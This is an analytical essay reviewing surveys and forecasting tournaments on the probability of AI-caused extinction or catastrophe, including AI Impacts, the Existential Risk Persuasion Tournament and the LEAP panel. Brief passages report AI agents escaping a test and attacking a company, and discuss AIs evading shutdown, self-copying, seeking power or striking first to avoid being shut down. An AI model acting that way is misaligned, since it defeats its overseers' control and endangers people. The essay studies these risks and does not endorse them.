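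The median answer to the general question doubled in about fourteen months, from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median tends to stay at 5% until half of the respondents say 10% or more, and then it jumps. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents said 10% or more, depending on the wording, and the share passed half only on the loss-of-control question. A fairly small shift in opinion was enough to double the median. The mean doesn't jump in this way, so it is the better guide to how much opinion moved.

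The answers were also old by the time they appeared. Respondents gave them about nineteen months before OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked the company Hugging Face, so they don't reflect how researchers reacted to that attack or to other events in 2025 and 2026. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* covers both the survey and the attack.

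Attitudes to the pace of development may have changed since then. In December 2024, 34% of respondents said faster progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% said slower progress and 29% said the current speed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The surveys and their questions differ, so the two results don't measure a trend.

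Researchers can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry mostly about problems they already see. When the surveyors asked in 2024 about the next thirty years, 83% of respondents thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought the same about powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

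### Three groups chosen in other ways

Three smaller polls from 2026 used similar questions and got very different answers, mostly because of who was answering.

In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The question didn't mention AI, so the figures also include nuclear war, pandemics and other causes. But the guest list probably explains most of the gap between these leaders and ordinary AI researchers, since few people choose to work on a danger they think negligible. A critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, had given them essays by the best-known supporters of those ideas, and had then reported what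 they agreed on. One of the organisers accepted that the guests leaned towards certain views but thought the essays had less influence than the critic implied. Even within this group, estimates ranged from 5% to 95%.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026, where Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. They used the general AI Impacts question, but told people to assume that AI companies would continue largely unimpeded, and gave them seven ranges to choose from. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both before and after the talk.

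Before Soares spoke, the mean was 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean in 2023. The assumption about unimpeded companies presumably raised it, and the ranges might have too, since most of them lie above 20%. People who choose to attend a talk with that title are also unlikely to be representative of the public. After a 13-minute talk, a longer conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and questions from the audience, the mean was 56.9%. This rise of about six points was far smaller than the initial 34-point gap between the audience and the researchers.

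Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them, though ten people are too few to show much. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to report a higher number after hearing the case for one, although the poll was anonymous.

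In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the general question to 241 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Their median estimate was 10% and their mean was 10.2%. The middle 90% of estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8% for the models and from 0% to 70% for the researchers who answered the same question in 2023.

That agreement is weak evidence about the risk. Developers train language models on human writing that probably includes reports of these surveys, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. The 241 answers may therefore repeat a few published estimates. Kauk did find that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical model's estimate rose from 7% at the cheapest end to 13.2% at the most expensive. This could reflect better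 reasoning about the risk or just differences in training.

| Group and date | Outcome and period | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Caused by AI, no time limit | 10% | 18.3% |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Any cause, before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience before the talk, March 2026 | Caused by AI if companies carry on unimpeded, no time limit | 40–60% | 50.5% |
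| Harvard audience after the talk | The same | 60–80% | 56.9% |
| Language models, November 2026 | Caused by AI, no time limit | 10% | 10.2% |

### People who didn't reply

AI Impacts had a much more carefully chosen sample than the summit or the book talk, because it invited everyone it could find from a fixed list of publications. But about 85% of them didn't reply in 2023, and about 90% didn't in 2024. If worried researchers were more likely to take part, the published figures are too high.

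Even a small bias of this kind would make the 10% median from 2024 too high. Only 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, so if researchers with such views were about 5% likelier to reply than everyone else, the median for all the researchers invited would be below 10%. The 5% median from 2023 is less sensitive to this bias. On the conditional question, 58% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcomes at least 5%, so the true median would be below 5% only if those researchers were more than a third likelier to reply.

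In reply to the charge of bias, Grace argues that most people couldn't have known from the invitation that the survey would mention extinction, and that very few dropped out when they found out. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. Grace also argues that a response rate of 15% is normal for a survey of this size. Another large survey of AI researchers, published in 2025, had a response rate of only 4%.

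Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts analyzed their answers separately and found that their median was also 5%. Committed safety researchers can't have produced that result, however eager they were to take part, because nearly all of them would have fallen outside this group.

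*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 results by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, also compares the people who replied with those who didn't. Most groups responded at similar rates. Women replied at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were also less likely to reply, and those who did gave higher estimates of the risk, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the figures.

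These checks can't rule out bias from people avoiding such surveys on principle. Twelve people who declined the 2024 survey told AI Impacts why, and two said they partly wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from this sort of research, such as attention to long-term risks at the expense of existing problems. Twelve people are far too few to estimate how common this motive is, but their answers show that some people have it.

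Some researchers also think the question has no useful answer. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts about the risk of AI causing extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put the risk at 60–80%. Others thought it was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said that people know far too little to make an estimate. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, at least 90% of the people shown each ordinary question answered it. So researchers who thought an estimate was impossible mostly either didn't take the survey or gave a number they didn't much believe.

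The sample also seems to miss many of the people closest to the most advanced systems. Portfolio reports that the surveyors think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences on the list. This could bias the figures in either direction, since the companies employ both safety researchers who are very worried and people who joined because they expect AI to go well.

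### What people mean by 5%

Another criticism is that people who aren't used to small probabilities write "5%" when they mean something like one in a million. Grace and colleagues cite some evidence for this from a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues. College graduates in that study gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower when they were shown the odds of other unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning.

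Grace doubts that this explains the survey results. A researcher who believed the chance was one in a million and felt obliged to enter a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%. Many respondents gave 10%, 20% or 50%, and it is unlikely that all of them meant a tiny chance. Those who had thought hardest about AI's effects gave estimates similar to other people's or somewhat higher, but they should have given the lowest ones if seeing more examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates.

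Many of the answers of 0% and 1% may well stand for fractions of a percent, as Grace accepts, but replacing them with those fractions would not change the median and would hardly change the mean.

There is more uncertainty about which outcome respondents have in mind. AI Impacts asked about extinction and disempowerment together because the surveyors cared about anything that would effectively end humanity's future, so nobody can tell how much of the 5% or 10% refers to extinction. Grace thinks the share may be low. Some respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those. A survey that asked about extinction and disempowerment separately would settle this fairly cheaply.

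### Whether people who build AI can forecast its effects

AI researchers know more than most people about how AI systems work and how quickly they have improved. But the chance of a catastrophe also depends on what companies, governments and criminals will do with AI, and researchers learn little about that from working in machine learning. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research but are not known to be skilled at forecasting.

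The answers about dates support their caution. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 50% chance of being feasible, and their combined answer was 17. The others gave the probability that it would be feasible within certain numbers of years, and their combined answer implied 34 years for the same 50% chance. The surveyors average the two versions because they don't know which is more accurate. If the wording can double the estimated time to HLMI, the third digit in a mean risk estimate of 18.3% is not meaningful.

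Averaging many rough guesses can give a good estimate if their errors cancel out, but it doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. Such optimism could raise their estimates of the risk by making them expect powerful AI too soon, or lower them by making them too confident that it will turn out well.

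Grace defends collecting the guesses anyway. The surveys show that some people who work in AI are worried about extinction, which people used to deny. Governments also have to rely on some view of the future when they decide whether to regulate AI or speed it up, and the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. She recommends treating the figures as rough estimates and a reason for more careful study.

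The first of these arguments is very strong, because it relies only on researchers answering honestly, not on their skill at forecasting. The second is weaker, since governments could also consult superforecasters, who have given much lower figures than AI researchers. But forecasters have also been badly wrong about AI. Kestin and Soares point out that AI systems became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted in 2021.

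## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the sceptics' follow-up

AI researchers and superforecasters have usually answered different questions about AI risk, so it is hard to tell how much they disagree. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions, asked both groups the same questions and offered participants money for persuading the others. This Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other possible causes of catastrophe. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI, and the institute reports their forecasts about AI separately.

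### Paying people for forecasts about 2100

The tournament had four stages. Participants made individual forecasts, wrote down their reasons, and revised both in teams. Each team summarised its members' main arguments for higher and lower figures, and the institute gave prizes for reasoning that helped others forecast better. Participants could not change their forecasts after 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these figures are much older than those of the institute's 2026 expert panel.

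Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to studying existential risk. Forecasters wait a long time to learn whether they were right, and short-term events that could stand in for the long-term outcome are hard to find. Forecasters also can't be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, because nobody would be alive to receive the prize.

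For questions about the years after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own probability and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those whose predictions were closest got the highest scores. If the median superforecaster said 0.4%, a participant who had predicted a median of 0.5% would outscore one who had predicted 5%, whatever either believed about the risk itself.

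The method assumes that if other people are trying hard to be right, the best way to predict their answers is to think hard about the question. That seems reasonable, but the method also rewards knowing what mistakes other people make. If every superforecaster underestimated AI in the same way, a participant who noticed would score best by predicting the low figure. In *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explains that most of the money rewarded persuading others, guessing other people's guesses, or correctly predicting steps on the way to extinction, such as a small pandemic, rather than forecasting extinction itself.

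### The forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts. The last two columns show the share of the century's risk that falls before 2030 and 2050, calculated by dividing each group's figures for those years by its figure for 2100.

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Share before 2030 | Share before 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
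| Global catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 2.9% | 42% |
| Global catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.5% | 34% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 0.7% | 37% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 0.03% | 8% |

The tournament defined extinction as AI reducing the human population below 5,000, and a global catastrophe as AI killing more than 10% of humanity. Permanent loss of control didn't count if it left people alive, so the experts' 3% covers fewer outcomes than most p(doom) figures, including the 5% from the AI Impacts surveys.

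Both groups thought that AI was very unlikely to cause either outcome by 2030. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction at one in a million, and the AI experts put it at one in 5,000. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the chance by 2100 would be about 0.001% on the superforecasters' figure and 0.2% on the experts'. The superforecasters' forecast for 2100 was almost 400 times as high as that, and the experts' was 15 times as high. The same people gave both forecasts at the same time, so a very low estimate for the next few years is little evidence that a forecaster thinks the century is safe.

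The two groups also place the danger at different times. The AI experts' extinction figures work out at an average of 0.054% a year between 2030 and 2050, and 0.038% a year after that. They seem to expect the worst period around the middle of the century, as people would if they thought a dangerous system was likely to arrive then. The superforecasters' yearly risk is 0.0015% between 2030 and 2050 and nearly five times higher in the second half of the century. (This is only approximate, because a median can come from a different person at each date.)

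The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters'. The ratio falls to 37 for extinction by 2050 and 8 by 2100, but the gap in percentage points grows from almost nothing to 2.6. Whether the groups disagree more about the near or the distant future therefore depends on the measure. Percentage points are probably better for deciding how much to spend on safety.

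Both groups thought that a catastrophe would probably not cause extinction. The superforecasters' probability of extinction by 2100 is 18% of their probability of catastrophe, and the AI experts' is 25%. For 2050, the shares are 4% and 22%. The superforecasters gave a similarly low answer on Carlsmith's fifth premise, a 5% chance that a trillion dollars of damage would grow into the disempowerment of humanity.

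The teams' written arguments explain some of this. Participants with low figures pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, and that hunting them down would take an AI great effort for little gain. They also expected people to defend themselves, and thought AI might improve security as well as weaken it. Participants with higher figures listed many ways for an AI to kill on that scale, including engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains. They added that an AI might strike first to avoid being shut down and would only have to succeed once. The argument about remote places works well against literal extinction, but it is much weaker against permanent loss of control, since a few thousand survivors in those places would have no control over the rest of the world.

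The superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe a low probability but did not dismiss the risk. They gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100, nearly twice their figure for AI, but only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, about a fifth of their figure for AI. The institute also asked everyone how they would divide three resources among the risks: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world that had not yet spent anything on preventing catastrophes. Both groups gave AI the largest share in every case but one. After the tournament, the superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk.

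### If AGI arrives by 2070

The superforecasters might have given low figures only because they expected powerful AI to arrive late or never. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that changes the world about as much as such systems would.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
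|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The first row differs from the earlier medians because it includes only the people who answered the later survey. The other two rows aren't limited to risk from AI, so they may include a little risk from other sources.

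When the forecasters assumed that AGI would be built, the superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled and the experts' tripled. This narrowed the gap between the groups from a factor of nine to a factor of six, so most of the disagreement must be about what happens once such systems exist. The groups also differ on how long the danger lasts. Of the total risk up to 2200, the experts place six-sevenths before 2100, whereas the superforecasters place two-thirds after it. The experts seem to expect the danger to be concentrated around the arrival of AGI, while the superforecasters seem to expect AGI to begin a long period of risk.

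### Disagreement within the groups

Forecasts varied a lot within each group. The AI experts in the top fifth for reciprocal scoring gave a 0.24% chance of extinction by 2100, less than a tenth of the 3% median for all AI experts. The superforecasters in their group's top fifth gave 0.088%, less than a quarter of their group's median. The best-scoring experts therefore gave a lower figure than the median superforecaster.

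The low figures deserve more weight if people who are good at predicting others' answers are also good at predicting events. There is some evidence that they are for short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds for 2100. The top fifth of AI experts is also only five people. Hadshar explains that superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' answers. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group whose members have often discussed forecasts with each other, so they may have known their friends' opinions.

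The choice of experts matters too. Many effective altruists worry about AI, and 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of that movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a participant, wrote that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. The institute says that its experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, generalists who study existential risk, and graduate students with a background in synthetic biology. Both accounts can be true, since McCluskey would have dealt mainly with his own team.

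The experts also dropped out more often than the superforecasters (51% compared with 19%), as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noticed. The reader suggested that experts who spend months debating existential risk with strangers are unusually open to strange ideas, and so more likely to accept arguments for a high risk. Nobody has tested this, but the AI Impacts surveys raise the same worry about who takes part.

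Another reader raised the project's experiment in which college graduates gave far lower estimates when they saw the odds of rare events, and wondered whether different wording would also sharply lower the experts' figures. An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be smaller for people who had already considered the question or were used to probabilities. The reader agreed, but pointed out that the effect on the public was so large that even a much weaker one could change the experts' figures a great deal. I think the reader is right that somebody should run the experiment on experts.

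Few participants changed their minds, even though they had months of discussion and were offered money for persuading others. Those who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear war and disease, so part of the disagreement about AI may be a more general disagreement about how fragile humanity is.

### The accuracy results of September 2025

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against what had happened. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers subjects from AI to climate technology and finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. According to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most and least accurate groups of participants, a difference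 that could easily be due to chance.

Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing would change and to assume that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median showed no sign of beating the trend rule. The questions somewhat favoured the simple rules, since many concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

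Neither group did well on AI. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to the four actual results.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
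| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less surprised every time, by a factor of between two and four. Rapid progress in language models contributed to all four results, so they weren't independent, and the evidence for the experts is a good deal weaker than the 65 to 1 or so that multiplying the factors together would give. Still, it seems that the experts had a better idea of how fast AI was improving, and that both groups expected slower progress.

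The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but the real price was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, while the true amount was 0.01 million. The experts predicted more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. The results therefore don't support a general rule for choosing between the two groups.

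They support even weaker conclusions about extinction. The institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100 were all close to zero.

Another reason for caution is that the AI questions were about progress. The mathematics results are evidence that AI is improving faster than expected, but they don't show whether people will be able to control it. Underestimating progress gives the superforecasters a reason to raise their estimates of extinction risk, but by their own account not by much. Their answers to the later survey suggest that if they had been certain in 2022 that AGI would exist by 2070, they would have raised their figure for extinction by 2100 to about 1%, still well below the 3% that the experts gave without that assumption.

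More results will come in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute will then also be able to test whether forecasters' accuracy over five to eight years correlates with their views of the long-term risk.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

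Some readers of the tournament's results thought the two sides simply hadn't talked enough. The institute tested this in April and May 2023, before publishing the results. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people for eight weeks of reading, online debate and video calls. The 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) had all put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the team expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them.

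Rosenberg and colleagues deliberately chose groups that disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how common either view is. The interesting question is whether the gap would shrink.

The definition of existential catastrophe was also narrower than usual. It required human extinction, or at least a million years with either a world economy below $1 trillion a year or a population below 1 million. An AI takeover wouldn't count if billions of people lived on comfortably but had no say over their future.

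| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Range at the start | 4% to 65% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Range at the end | 2.4% to 55% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The medians moved slightly towards each other, but the debate achieved less than even this small change suggests. Six of the concerned participants lowered their figures, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another of the six had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover, which isn't clearly more optimistic. Among the sceptics, five raised their figures, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

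The sceptics disagreed widely with each other. At the start, their estimates ranged from one in a billion to 3%, a 30-million-fold difference. By the end, the most worried sceptic and the least worried concerned participant were only 0.4 percentage points apart.

The two groups might have agreed more about a disaster that killed most people, because killing everybody is so hard. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic gave 1% and the median concerned participant 32%. That shrinks the gap from a factor of 167 to 32. The argument about remote survivors therefore accounts for part of the gap, but a large disagreement remains.

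### Misunderstanding and different starting points

The study tested four explanations for the disagreement, including that the groups hadn't engaged with each other or didn't understand each other's arguments. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked each group to summarise the best arguments for both views, and each group's account of the opposing view mostly matched what its opponents had written. They count this as moderate evidence that misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of the disagreement.

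A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's case left out its first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics thought instead that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. Lifland made almost the same complaint about Carlsmith's six premises. This choice of framing may matter more than any single fact the participants disputed.

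Another explanation was that the groups have different worldviews. The sceptics usually started by assuming that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the history of other animals, many of which died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than the sceptics did, who wanted real examples.

One reader defended the concerned group on this last point, arguing that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory to explain why it will happen, whereas a sceptic can simply say that it has never happened before. Another reader accepted this explanation but didn't think it helped, because long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. This reader saw the failure to persuade people with good forecasting records as a strong sign that the argument wasn't good enough.

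The accuracy results partly support each of these readers. Across all 38 questions, predicting no change was more accurate than the typical participant, so caution about predictions of change is generally sensible. But that caution worked worst on the AI questions, where it hurt the superforecasters' accuracy most.

### Evidence that could arrive by 2030

Another possible explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years, in which case waiting would eventually settle the argument. Participants and staff suggested about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change somebody's view of the risk by 2100. The study collected quick forecasts on 33 of them and longer ones on the most promising.

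One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted to see these abilities demonstrated, while the concerned participants would be reassured if years of progress passed without one. On average, learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

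Part of the reason is mathematical. A consistent person's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance that some reassuring event will happen. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The average is

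0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

The same rule strictly limits how likely sceptics can think they are to become much more worried. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12% can't see more than a 12% chance of ever raising their estimate to 1% or above, because 12% of 1% is already 0.12%. They also can't see more than a 0.6% chance of ever reaching the concerned group's 20%. A sceptic who thought strong evidence of danger was fairly likely to appear in the next few years would have to be less sceptical now. So sceptics who say they don't expect to change their minds by 2030 are partly repeating their original estimate.

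This limit applies to the average change people expect in their views across all possible outcomes, so an event they thought very unlikely could still change their views a lot. The study's figures also cover only one question at a time, because participants weren't asked what they would think if several surprising things happened together.

The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics cared most about new lethal technologies and harmful attempts by AI to gain power. Progress on many AI abilities and the near-term effects of AI on the economy were weak cruxes for both. Each group expected to learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds. That could be sensible, since people you trust may have noticed something you missed, but it could also keep a group from changing its view if everyone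 waits for someone else to change first.

In a separate project, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched harder for questions of this kind. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, asking them to name events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would clearly change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of the risk.

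McCaslin and colleagues then scored each question by what share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction its answer would remove on average. A question that settled the matter would score 100%. A question scores well only if the event it asks about is both fairly likely and important, so a question about a shocking but almost impossible event scores close to zero.

| Question | Date | Average score |
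|---|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people in a country of basic rights or access | 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the main method behind current AI | 2030 | 1.68% |
| Developers must disable an AI that seeks power, at a cost above $5 million | 2050 | 1.59% |
| Pathogens able to cause extinction become feasible | 2030 | 1.37% |

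The question about rights and access covers events such as AI systems keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens out of a national election. Both this question and the one about disabling an AI are about early warnings.

For comparison, the team scored ten of the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting sites, and the best reached only 0.28%. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the ones from the interviews were about nine times as informative on average, but even the best of them would remove less than 4% of the uncertainty. These scores come from eight fairly sceptical people, whose forecasts were often very quick, so the ranking could easily change with a larger group.

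### Agreement over a thousand years

The best-supported explanation was that the groups had different long-term expectations. They hardly disagreed about whether powerful AI would come. The median probability that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned participants. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

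Some sceptics explained the delay by saying that an AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. This may be why they expected AI to do almost all mental work by 2100 but gave it a tiny chance of ending humanity by then.

The two groups' forecasts are much closer over the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would lead to a very bad outcome in that time, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. The sceptics' figure is 250 times their 0.12% forecast for 2100, while the concerned group's is twice its 20% forecast.

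But the longer question also covered more outcomes. It counted human extinction caused by AI, whether intentionally, by accident or through human misuse; a 50% fall in the human population caused by misaligned AI; and a fall in average human wellbeing below 4 out of 10 because of AI misalignment, accidents or misuse. Humanity could recover from either of the last two, so the 30% and 40% are not p(doom) figures. Because the time horizon and the outcomes changed together, it is impossible to tell how much of the agreement comes from each.

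A rough calculation suggests that the sceptics expect most of the danger to come late. If their 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100, but they gave only a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity by then. A fall in wellbeing might explain the difference, but a risk that rises over the centuries fits better with their answer of 2450.

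This agreement doesn't help much in estimating the risk within the lifetime of a child born today, because the concerned participants put at least half of their 40% in this century, while the sceptics seem to put nearly all of their 30% after that lifetime.

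## The 2026 expert panel and automated forecasts of smaller AI disasters

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying the same people about AI every month. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) will run until 2028 and includes more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Of the experts, 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 over two years to create the panel.

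Ezra Karger, one of the institute's researchers, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* why it is useful to repeat forecasting questions over time. Economists have regularly asked forecasters about inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s, so they can see how expectations change. Nobody has a comparable record for existential risk. The AI Impacts surveys come closest, but different people answered each time, so a higher median could mean that researchers had changed their minds or just that the new respondents were already more worried.

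LEAP can detect changes of mind because it questions the same people more than once. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave nine months apart. They rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a scale where electricity scores 8 and agriculture scores 9. Both groups' averages rose slightly, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

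### What the panel expects by 2030, 2050 and 2100

The panel's ninth set of questions, run from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was about disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a global catastrophe as the death, within a five-year period, of more than 10% of the people alive at its start. For some questions AI had to be the direct cause, but even those answers aren't p(doom) estimates.

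The institute also asked experts to assume slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI.

| Assumption about AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
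|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the rapid scenario as about five times as dangerous as the slow one. That is true for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the factor is more than 12.

The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, or 15% by 2100 if progress is rapid. Subtracting the AI figures for 2100 leaves about five percentage points in both cases. Subtracting medians is crude, but the result suggests that experts attribute nearly all the extra danger of rapid progress to AI itself. When the institute calculated AI's share of the century's catastrophic risk separately for each expert, the median was 67% in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one.

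Experts who gave AI a large share thought it was becoming so involved in every kind of danger that, in the institute's words, "a genuinely AI-free catastrophe is hard to imagine". Others thought nuclear war, pandemics and similar dangers were substantial risks even without AI. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first.

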